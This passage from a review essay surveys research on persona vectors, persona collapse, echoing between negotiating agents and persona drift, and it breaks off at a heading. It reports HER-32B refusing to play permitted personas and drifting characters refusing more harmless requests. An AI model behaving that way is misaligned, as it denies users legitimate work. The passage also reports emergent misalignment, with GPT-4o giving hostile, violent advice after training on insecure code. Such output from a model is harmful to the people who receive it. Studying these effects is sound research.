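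The first hypothesis is that a persona vector, a single direction in the model's internal activity, influences its behaviour in almost every context. Much of the evidence comes from a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, it also expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice on unrelated topics. Training probably strengthened a direction for an "evil" character that the model already had, since the code could hardly have taught it those views.

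This sounds like the narrowing hypothesis, since a gateway makes some responses easier to reach and others harder. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment that gives it some support. An internal signal for how much a model likes a task was strong for creative writing when the model was its usual assistant, and strong for writing a phishing email when it played an evil persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing Darwin or Thucydides hardly changed which statements a model internally treated as true.

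Beckmann and Butlin explain the difference by distinguishing personas from roles. They use "persona" to mean a stable character that the model returns to in many contexts, such as the helpful assistant. A role such as Darwin may be only a thin layer on top of that character. On this view, most persona prompts, including "You are a physicist", would probably create roles that leave the model's knowledge intact.

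The second hypothesis is that persona directions form a space with few dimensions. The main evidence comes from a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each character. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to stranger ones, such as demon and sage. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of fairly small models.

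The third hypothesis is that this space contains stable regions, which a model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. The evidence is strongest for a helpful-assistant region. There is partial evidence for an evil region, because training on very different harmful data leads models to similar internal states. A third candidate region belongs to a character called Aura, which claims to be conscious and can appear after long conversations about the model's inner life.

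### What this implies for two characters

If these hypotheses are right, the risk of interference should depend on which characters appear in the same text. A physicist and a mathematician are both close to the ordinary assistant, so a model could play both without leaving that region. A helpful assistant and a murderous villain may belong to different regions, and a model that has settled into one might have trouble switching to the other. The hypotheses don't directly predict what happens when two personas alternate, because the evidence mostly concerns a model that moves from one persona to another and stays there.

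It may also matter whether the model speaks as a character or writes about one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared internal features in both situations in *Many Are My Names* (2026). When a model played a role in conversation, it kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but characters in stories it wrote lacked this core. Two characters in a script may therefore have less in common internally than two roles that a chatbot plays in turn.

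Models seem able to represent two speakers separately. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. In a small, related experiment, Beckmann and Butlin measured Qwen 3 32B's position along a direction from assistant to non-assistant while it processed a conversation that normally leads it to adopt a persona called Aura. When they forced the model to remain an assistant in its own replies, its position during the user's messages hardly changed. The model seemed to use the same direction to represent the user, independently of the character it was playing.

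A second experiment shows how a persona can carry over from one turn to the next. When a model writes a new word, it draws on stored internal activity from earlier words. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and, without changing the text, shifted the stored activity for only the model's own words about 15% towards the assistant. The model had described itself as a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the change, but called itself a language model every time afterwards.

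This suggests how personas could interfere with each other in a shared conversation. If the model has just spoken as a greedy bargainer, the stored activity from those lines could make the fair bargainer's next line greedier. Two agents with separate contexts would avoid this effect, even if they ran on the same weights, because the fair agent would not have produced the greedy lines. It would still read them as messages, though, and its replies could start to resemble them.

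## Many personas on shared weights, and separate models for separate experts

Separate contexts keep the personas' prompts and drafts apart, but the agents still run on the same weights. If a model has a habit, such as avoiding strong opinions, every agent may share it. This is hard to notice in a conversation between two agents, but easier when one model plays a thousand people who each answer the same questions alone.

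### A thousand people played by one model

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, did this with eight models. They described each persona with 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, politics and hobbies, and set traits such as neuroticism and agreeableness to low, neutral or high. They drew 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. The remaining 1,144 included many unusual but possible people.

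Each persona rated 44 statements about its own personality from 1 to 5, judged 131 moral dilemmas on a similar scale and introduced itself three times. No persona saw another's prompt or answers. For the personality questionnaire, the researchers compared the models with 2,058 people in the United States.

On this questionnaire, most models showed what the researchers call persona collapse, in which agents with different persona prompts behaved more alike than the people they represented. The researchers measured this by treating each set of 44 ratings as a point in 44-dimensional space and calculating three numbers.

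The first is coverage. The researchers drew a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person.

The second is uniformity, which shows whether the simulated people form clumps:

uniformity = R / (R + S)

R is the total distance from a set of random positions to the nearest simulated person, and S is the total distance from an equal number of simulated people to their nearest neighbours. If random positions are on average 0.9 from the nearest simulated person, and simulated people are on average 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, the result is 0.9. An irregular scatter gives about 0.5, and tight clumps give a value close to 1.

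The third is complexity, which estimates how many independent ways people differ in. If people were spread along a line, looking twice as far from one of them would reveal twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface, it would reveal four times as many. The estimate uses this relationship in reverse:

complexity = 1 / average of log(distance to the furthest of the k nearest neighbours / distance to each nearer one)

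Complexity catches a failure that coverage can miss. In the researchers' illustration, points along a single line reached 89% of the human spheres.

The last column of the table gives the number of answer options that the personas effectively used on the moral dilemmas, from 1 if they all chose the same option to 5 if they used all five equally.

| Who answers | Personality: coverage | Personality: uniformity | Personality: complexity | Moral dilemmas: complexity | Moral dilemmas: options used |
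|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 32.3 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 45.3 | 4.27 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 38.5 | 3.21 |
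| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 42.6 | 2.86 |

People have a coverage of 1.00 because the study compares them with themselves. A second group of people would also miss some spheres, so 1.00 is a slightly too strict target. The gap in complexity is more informative, since seven of the eight models reached at most about half the human value. MiniMax-M2-Her varied more than people did, but its personas were almost entirely outside the human range.

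A model can collapse on one task and not on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained on characters from literature, did worst on personality. It used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 84% of its answers were 3. But on the moral dilemmas, it gave the widest range of answers of any model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer to 17 of the dilemmas.

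The personas' moral judgements were not compared with people's. The prompt also instructed the model to judge as an impartial observer, which gave the personas less reason to disagree and may be why a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements.

Simulating more people did not solve the problem, as coverage and complexity grew only slowly when the number of personas increased from 50 to 1,100. But some of the clumping may come from the prompts. A real person can be slightly more sociable than average, but these personas were low, neutral or high on each trait, so a model that follows its instructions closely will tend to produce separate groups.

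### Differences that are too large

The models that followed the assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. In the five models whose expressed traits best matched the assigned ones, Xiao and colleagues found that the averages for personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 7.7 to 13.7 times the typical spread within a group.

The researchers compare these numbers with differences between groups of people in personality research, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the personas are sorted by the trait itself, while groups such as men and women are not. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the top third and the bottom third is about 4.1. The gaps between the models' personas are still larger than this, so agents on shared weights can be too similar within a group and too different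 between groups.

Extra training for role-play narrowed the population further. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, the role-play model built on it. Coverage was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.56 and 0.38 for the two role-play models built on it.

### The accountant a model refused to play

In their introductions, the personas stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86% of the time, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. People who have just met rarely announce their class either, and the study had no introductions by real people for comparison, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the models ignored age and class.

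The introductions can also vary without the personas being distinct. For MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation in writing style came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences among each persona's three attempts.

HER-32B sometimes refused to play people with intellectual disabilities, citing rules against stereotypes. It also refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. Xiao and colleagues see this second refusal as a stereotype about accountants, since nervous and disagreeable ones certainly exist. They are right about the personality, but an accountant with no education is less plausible, and their own screening could have excluded that profile. Giving the accountant a separate agent on the same weights would not prevent the refusal.

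### More detail, less difference

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that describing personas in more detail can make them more alike. They began with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each stage, they asked all the personas the same questions about topics such as adverts and lifestyle. They averaged the model's internal activity over each persona's answers and used these averages to measure how far apart the personas were.

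| Model | Age and gender | Education added | Decision style added | Background added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, before post-training | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-72B, after post-training | 14.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, before post-training | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, after post-training | 14.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The detailed personas end up about equally far apart with or without post-training. The main difference is that post-training separates the simple personas better, so the distances shrink by a larger percentage when the personas become detailed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude from this percentage that post-training makes the collapse worse, but it mostly reflects the wider starting distance.

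Part of the drop comes from averaging in personas that the model treats as the same. Suppose four personas with different ages and genders are equally far apart, and each is split into three versions with different education levels that make no difference to the model. Each of the 12 personas then has 11 others to compare with, and the two that share its age and gender are at distance zero. The average distance falls by 2/11, or 18%, which is too little to explain why the distances after post-training fell by more than half.

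Longer prompts don't explain the drop either. When the researchers expressed the same attributes in 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distances in Qwen-72B ranged from 9.9 to 15.4, and the longest prompt produced the largest distance. They suggest that the attributes interfere with each other, much as one steering vector can weaken the trait that another strengthens. This interference occurs within a single persona, so separate agents can't remove it.

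How far apart the personas are also depends on their attributes. On Qwen-72B, personas built from the attribute combinations that had worked best in other tests were 15.8 apart on average, compared with 5.9 for the worst combinations. Education and gender often combined well, while politics and income often did not.

Simple personas also predicted real behaviour better than detailed ones. In one test, agents predicted whether marketing emails would get many or few clicks, and the researchers averaged their predictions. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles and 50.0% for a model with no persona. For posts by fashion, airline and technology companies, the simple personas scored about 62%, and the detailed profiles between 47% and 54%.

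The profiles differed in more than their level of detail, though, because they described each company's ideal customers, who may not resemble everyone who sees a post. Description length also affected the results. With the same attributes in descriptions of different lengths, accuracy on the posts ranged from 53.8% to 63.7%, with no clear trend. That range is about as wide as the gap between simple personas and detailed profiles.

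The researchers also tested whether simulated groups disagree where real groups do. They chose pairs of demographic groups with strong differences of opinion and correlated the size of each real disagreement with its size in the simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly makes a high correlation harder to reach, but it doesn't explain the negative correlations.

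### The model behind the persona

Agents that run on the same weights also write in a similar way. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) describes a simulated social network on which agents wrote 145,090 posts and comments. The 43 personas came from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and each prompt included a biography and up to five earlier posts. The researchers assigned the personas to five models from different companies, in combinations that varied across many runs.

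A simple classifier, trained to identify the author of a text from its words and letter patterns, picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. It picked the right model out of five in 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, and in 90% of cases for personas it had not seen in training.

Picking the right model out of five is much easier than picking the right persona out of 43, so these percentages don't prove that the model matters more than the persona. In a second, fairer test, the researchers averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, then looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, it was the same model playing a different persona. Chance would have given about 20% if every persona had appeared on every model.

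Two agents with different personas on the same model are therefore likely to write more alike than two agents with the same persona on different models. Even so, among texts by a single model, the classifier identified the persona 9 to 22 times as often as chance would predict.

The classifier also measures vocabulary rather than knowledge or judgement. Typical phrases included "audit trail" for gpt-oss-20b and "beautifully captures" for GLM-4. Agents that share such phrases can still reach different conclusions, so the result is better evidence of a shared style than of shared beliefs.

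### Adding agents that run on the same model

If agents on the same weights resemble each other, each extra agent should add less. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* tested this by varying the number of agents from one to eight. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion so far and added a reply. The first agent then gave the final answer.

Adding agents only made the results worse with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the number of agents grew. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on reasoning questions was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

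Larger teams also produce longer discussions, which can make a model less accurate. The researchers therefore added neutral text so that every discussion had the same length. Qwen2.5-72B then scored 60.8% on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. The peak at four agents could easily be due to chance, because the test had only 17 algebra questions, each asked three times. The scores represent 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51.

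The teams may also have been less diverse than their profiles suggest. The software offered only four personalities (friendly, sceptical, neutral and aggressive), so a team of eight had to repeat some, and the last agent always had to be aggressive. Removing the personalities, beliefs or areas of expertise changed the scores but not the general pattern, so the decline seems to come more from the discussion itself than from a clash of personas.

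Agents can also appear to be working together when they are only repeating an answer. On philosophy questions, Llama's accuracy fell with medium-sized teams and partly recovered with eight agents. In the example the researchers examined, enough agents repeated the right answer to outweigh earlier mistakes in the discussion.

### The argument for several models

Agents that run on different models might have more to offer each other. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, argue that one model is not enough for many realistic tasks because it underrepresents three things:

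- Data: training uses a snapshot of the available text, which goes out of date, leaves out private documents and contains little from smaller languages and dialects.
- Skills: no single model is best at everything. In November 2024, a different model led each of three well-known rankings.
- People: models tend to reproduce majority opinions and Western culture, and a small group of developers decides how they behave.

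A model that has never seen a hospital's records can't recall them, whether it plays a doctor, a nurse or a team of ten specialists. Separate weights can therefore be useful even if personas don't interfere with each other and the narrowing hypothesis is wrong, but only if the models have learned different things.

Feng and colleagues distinguish four levels at which models can work together. At the first, a program sends each question to the most suitable model, or tries a cheap model first and a stronger one if the answer is poor. At the second, models exchange text, as the teams did in most of the experiments so far. For example, a hospital could keep private records in its own small model, which would exchange messages with a larger general one.

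At the third level, the system combines the models' probabilities for each word. In an invented example, the next word must be "liable" or "guilty". A general model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a legal model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.48 and 0.08, which are then rescaled to add up to 1, giving about 0.86 and 0.14. This favours words to which both models give a high probability, but it produces a single voice, so it can't keep two characters apart.

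At the fourth level, developers combine parts of the weights themselves. The parts can be whole models or small trained add-ons.

This is a position paper with no new experiments. Feng and colleagues respond to the objection that developers could just improve one model by arguing that training a model for one skill can damage others, and that a model does not always use the documents it is given. They also admit that several models can cost more to run, that one model's mistake can cause errors in the next, and that it is hard to change one part of a combined system without affecting the rest.

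### A small add-on for each character

Training a complete model for every character would be expensive. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

output = W × x + scale × B × A × x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the add-on contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

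*Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to let one model play many characters. Each character has its own columns of B and rows of A, and training on that character's dialogue changes only those. When a user asks for a character, Neeko compares the request with the stored profiles and activates the add-on that fits best, so it can find a Harry Potter villain from a description that doesn't name the character.

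Neeko can also learn new characters. If it has little dialogue to train on, it blends the existing add-ons according to how well they match the new character's profile. If it has plenty, it trains a new add-on and leaves the others unchanged. A single shared add-on tends to get worse at its old characters when developers train it on a new one.

Each character has its own add-on weights, but the characters share a context, so the active one still reads everything that earlier ones said. Yu and colleagues define a score for whether one character's traits carry over to the next, but leave it out of their main comparison.

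That comparison shows how much worse the replies are when characters share one add-on. GPT-3.5 graded the replies on seven criteria, and the table shows four of them.

| Criterion | LLaMA-2: shared | LLaMA-2: Neeko | ChatGLM: shared | ChatGLM: Neeko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like the character | 6.23 | 6.12 | 6.03 | 5.99 |
| Speaks like the character | 5.00 | 4.96 | 5.21 | 5.15 |
| Knows the character's world | 5.46 | 5.68 | 5.59 | 5.70 |
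| Stays in character | 3.05 | 3.17 | 3.67 | 4.01 |
| Average of all seven | 5.54 | 5.61 | 5.65 | 5.74 |

Sharing an add-on lowered the average score by less than 0.1 points. The characters' behaviour and way of speaking both scored slightly higher with the shared add-on, though these should have suffered most if sharing had blurred the characters together. Neeko did better at knowledge and at staying in character over a long conversation.

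Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyCoRA* that separate add-ons also have a disadvantage, because each learns from only one character's dialogue and misses what the characters have in common. In their system, all the characters share table B, while a small network produces a different table A for each one.

This half-shared design usually did a little better than a fully shared add-on. On questions about the characters' own backgrounds, a score for overlap with reference answers rose from 31.65 to 32.51 with Qwen2.5-7B in Chinese, and from 31.14 to 31.31 with LLaMA-2-7B in English. If characters interfered with each other in a shared add-on, separating them should have helped more in English, where the test had 95 characters, than in Chinese, where it had five. This is a rough comparison because the models and languages also differed.

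Newer systems need less training for each character. According to *PHASE-Tree* (2026), several produce an add-on directly from a written profile or similar description. Running many add-ons at once also seems to do little damage. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) combined 20 add-ons for each input and found that only about 16% of the pairs pushed the model's internal activity in opposing directions. However, those add-ons were for tasks, and characters may conflict more than tasks do.

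### Memory, speed and attention

Add-ons are small, but a team of agents that uses them can need a lot of memory. Different add-ons make the model's internal activity slightly different for the same text, so each agent normally has to process the text and store the results separately.

In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) measured this memory use with a team of three agents on models with 8 billion parameters. One agent had an add-on for planning, another for using tools and the third for reviewing the work. A graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory ran out of space when the text reached about 66,000 tokens.

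The obvious way to save memory is to let all three agents share one stored copy of the model's activity. This made the team up to about 2.5 times as fast, but lowered its average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model and test. The loss shows one role affecting another inside the model. The agents read the same kind of text, but relied on activity that another role's add-on had partly shaped. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Aura, in which a change to stored activity brought back the assistant, suggests the same.

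Jeon and colleagues avoided most of the loss by storing the base model's part of the activity once and each add-on's small contribution separately. Average accuracy then fell by at most 0.7 points. A faster version that shared more of the activity lost at most 1.5 points and was almost as fast as full sharing. Completely different models can't share their stored activity this way, so each has to process the whole text itself.

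Mixing models can also affect which agents get attention. In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network of agents, those running on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of the comments. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small. With four models in the network, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, compared with 5.6% for the persona. These agents had no shared task, but in a team that did, a similar preference could favour an agent with an appealing style over one with the right answer.

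### Different models, the same mistakes

Models are most useful for checking each other when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models did this more often. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

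*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Voting contributes to this result along with shared mistakes, because it gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. *RAL2M* (2026) describes how several weaker models can make the same mistake and outvote a stronger one. It attributes much of the similarity between models to overlapping training text. Physicist and historian personas that run on two general-purpose models may therefore have much the same knowledge, despite having separate weights. Mixing GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku also brought no clear benefit in the earlier pilot.

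Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability, using majority votes. On MMLU-Pro, the diverse groups gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests.

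Wrong answers fell most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer right answers, because they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it might in medicine or law.

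## Agents that lose their role while talking to each other

Agents that bargain or debate have to read each other's messages, which can undo some of the separation that simulated people have when each fills in a questionnaire alone. Sometimes an agent drops its role and starts to talk like its partner. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named this failure in *Echoing* and measured it in more than 2,500 conversations.

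### A customer who talks like the hotel

Each agent in their study had its own prompt, goals and tools, and received only the other agent's messages. In three settings, a customer dealt with a seller to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies, and the fourth was a medical consultation. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three sellers, for 66 configurations.

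In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the hotel. The hotel offers late checkout for another $20, which would bring the price to $160 a night, and asks whether to go ahead. The customer should accept, refuse or bargain. Instead it replies "I've saved that offer for you", lists what the guest will get and asks if it can help with anything else. The hotel agent doesn't object and confirms the booking at $160.

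The published customer prompt sets a limit of $150. The customer gains a point for every dollar below the limit, loses one for every dollar above it and gains three for late checkout. By that scoring, the extra leaves the customer 17 points worse off. The conversation still counts as a success because the agents booked a room. About 93% of conversations ended in a deal, and the analysis covers only those.

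Echoing doesn't always cost the customer money. In another conversation, a dealer asks $36,000 for a car with a backup camera. The buyer replies as if it were the dealer, offering to sell the same car for $35,000, and the dealer agrees.

Some of these replies may have been meant for the human user instead of the hotel. The customer agent was told to book a room on behalf of a human, so "I've saved that offer for you" would make sense as a report to that human. One customer agent planned in its written reasoning to send the details "back to the user", although only the hotel would read them. According to the prompt, the customer also had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which sounds like an instruction for a hotel. But misdirected messages can't explain another customer's closing line, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel".

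### How often it happens

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether an agent had taken on its partner's role in each completed conversation and, if so, in which message. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 91% of the time. The paper mentions 150 reviewed conversations, but its published figures fit a check of 90. The reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 cases GPT-4o had flagged and found two more among the 45 conversations it had cleared. On a larger sample, three other judge models flagged 38% to 46% of conversations, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. The researchers therefore suspect that their rates are too low, but the human check provides little evidence of this.

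In the sales conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed 64% to 73% of the time and GPT-5 only 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when ordering supplies to 58% when buying a car. Models that reasoned before replying averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer explicitly that the hotel's success was not its responsibility didn't solve the problem either. These models are all old now, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current ones would echo.

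Customer agents echoed their partners more than seller agents did. Some of this apparent imitation may be customer agents falling back into their default manner. Developers train chatbots to be helpful service providers, so a customer agent that does this will sound like a hotel. Copying alone would not easily explain the difference, because hotel agents should then start to talk like guests about as often.

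### Why it starts around turn seven

When an agent echoed, it first did so at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues also report that echoing becomes more likely as a conversation goes on, and suggest that the role prompt loses influence as more text accumulates. But most of these conversations ended within ten turns, so turn seven or eight was also when the agents were closing the deal. Agents are probably most likely to slip into a hotel's stock phrases when confirming a booking or saying goodbye. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed, did so around turns three and four, which doesn't look like a gradual loss of influence. Having some agents close the deal at turn three and others at turn 20 would show whether echoing depends on the length of the conversation or on closing the deal.

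The most effective remedy in the study made each agent fill in two fields at every turn, first a short description of its role and then its message. The software passed on only the message. This cut echoing to about 9%, perhaps because a model that has just written "customer" is more likely to continue as one. The test covered GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not the Gemini models, one of which performed worst, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the overall averages.

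In an earlier attempt, the researchers added reminders of the role to the agent's own past messages, but the agent began including the reminders in its messages to its partner.

### The same words with different labels

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested whether the way an agent receives the conversation history makes a difference. In their simulations, a client with a detailed persona asks a responder for advice, for example on a legal or family problem. In the standard version, the history has fixed speaker labels. In the new version, the software relabels it for whichever agent is about to speak:

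label = SELF if this agent wrote the message, otherwise PARTNER

The words, their order, the personas and the models stay the same. The table shows the percentage of conversations with the standard history in which human reviewers found echoing.

| Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
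| Qwen-Plus | 9 | 33 | 19 |

With the new labels, the human reviewers found no echoing in any pairing. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, and in one pairing it flagged slightly more than before. The finding of no echoing therefore depends on the reviewers being right.

The agents still read everything their partners wrote, so exposure to another role's words isn't enough to cause echoing. The model must also fail to distinguish its own words from its partner's. The same misattribution could make personas interfere with each other in a single output, and it evidently can happen between separate agents too.

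Labels are probably not the whole explanation, because the agents in *Echoing* seem to have had useful ones. The software stored each agent's own messages under the label "assistant", and the agents' reasoning sometimes referred to "the user". A model trained to help users may treat a hotel labelled "the user" as someone to serve. Researchers could test this by changing only the other agent's label.

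### National personas that give way

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had found related problems in GPT-3.5. Groups of five agents, each with a nationality, discussed questions about international relations. Each agent also answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers describe three kinds of failure:

- Conformity: an agent sides with the others during the discussion, but gives a different opinion in private both before and after.
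- Confabulation: an agent's final opinion matches neither its first answer nor anything the group said. This was true of 15.6% of final opinions after debates and 8.9% after collaborative discussions.
- Impersonation: an agent speaks as someone of another nationality, which happened in 3.1% of debate messages and 0.3% of collaborative ones.

Debating agents confabulated and impersonated more, even though they had instructions to stand by their beliefs. Impersonation usually followed a message that mentioned a country nobody in the group represented. The agent that spoke first sometimes changed its opinion before anyone else had spoken, when it had seen only who was taking part, so neither a long conversation nor a persuasive argument can explain those changes.

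Disagreement doesn't explain all the changes. Even when all five agents started with the same answer, 29% gave a different one at the end, compared with 53% of agents that started as the only dissenter. Having some agents answer twice without discussion would show how much of the change is random.

Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't clearly separate its own identity from the rest of the chat. It treats the other speakers as part of its prompt, which may lead it to express opinions associated with them.

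### Whose answer the others accept

The persona attached to a message can also affect how other agents receive it. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave two agents conflicting prewritten answers to science questions or contested claims, then changed the agents' gender or race while keeping the answers the same. They call a persona trustworthy if an agent with no persona often adopts its answer, and insistent if an agent with that persona rarely gives up its own answer.

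Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the most and least trusted personas differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points after a single exchange. The gap between the most and least insistent personas was 4.7 points. Agents with White personas persuaded GPT-4o 66.4% of the time, while those with Black, Hispanic and Asian personas persuaded it 76% to 79% of the time.

White agents were the least trusted in all six combinations of model and task. Male agents were the least trusted of the five gender personas in four combinations, but the most trusted in one. Li and colleagues also conclude that male and White agents are less insistent, but their detailed scores support this less well. In GPT-4o's debates, for example, female and Asian agents gave way most often.

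Agents usually gave in more readily to other agents with the same persona. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its stance in 46.0% of debates between agents of the same race, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. These biases persisted in longer discussions and larger groups.

This creates a problem for teams of specialists that a single call with no personas would not have. If an agent knows that a message comes from "the physicist", it could respond to the title as well as the argument. Li and colleagues tested only gender and race, so the effect of professions is a guess. Hiding the sender's persona would be a simple precaution.

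### Long conversations without a second agent

To isolate the effect of conversation length, researchers need a conversation without a second agent that reacts and drifts. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models this way as they played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each model answered more than 100 questions from a fixed list, which were either interview questions about the character or everyday requests such as recipes and travel plans.

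The characters' knowledge, style and personality became less faithful in both cases. The number of word patterns that distinguished them from the same models without a persona fell by 41%. Even the longest conversations were well within the amount of text the models can process, so the persona prompt was still in their input. Larger models also drifted, but less.

As the characters faded, other behaviour also moved towards that of the ordinary assistant:

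- Instruction-following: the models were worse at general tasks in character than without a persona. During interviews, this gap closed. With everyday requests, quality first rose and then fell, and it eventually fell for models without a persona too.
- Safety: at first, the characters answered harmful requests more often than the ordinary assistant. By the end, they refused nearly as often as it did. After long interviews, they also refused more harmless requests.

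Agents drifted out of character faster when given everyday requests than when interviewed, even when the conversations contained the same amount of text. So what the other side writes affects how quickly an agent loses its role, even if those messages come from a fixed list.

Newer models still drift from their personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other recent models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend, played by a neutral agent, about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, half of them by the student.

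Repeating the whole persona prompt during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method slowed it by 87%, with a final average of 18.9. It used a monitor that detected which symptoms had faded and generated specific instructions to bring them back. However, the monitor used the same symptom ratings that measured success, so it was partly optimising the agent for that measure. The study also had no real students for comparison, and they too might show fewer symptoms after describing the most difficult parts of their day.

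Models sometimes drift away from their usual assistant manner rather than back to it, as *ContextEcho* (2026) found in long coding sessions with models from ten organisations. Shortening the history didn't reliably restore that manner, but inserting a single example exchange did. The main comparison used one coding session, and it measured how the models wrote, not how they represented their character internally.

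The conversation partner and the length of the conversation can therefore each weaken a persona independently. Li and colleagues found effects after one exchange, when length could hardly matter, and the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded even though there was no second agent. In the hotel conversations, both influences push the customer towards talking like an ordinary assistant, because the hotel agent already talks much like one. We can't tell from the published rates how much each contributes.

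### What agents report and what they do

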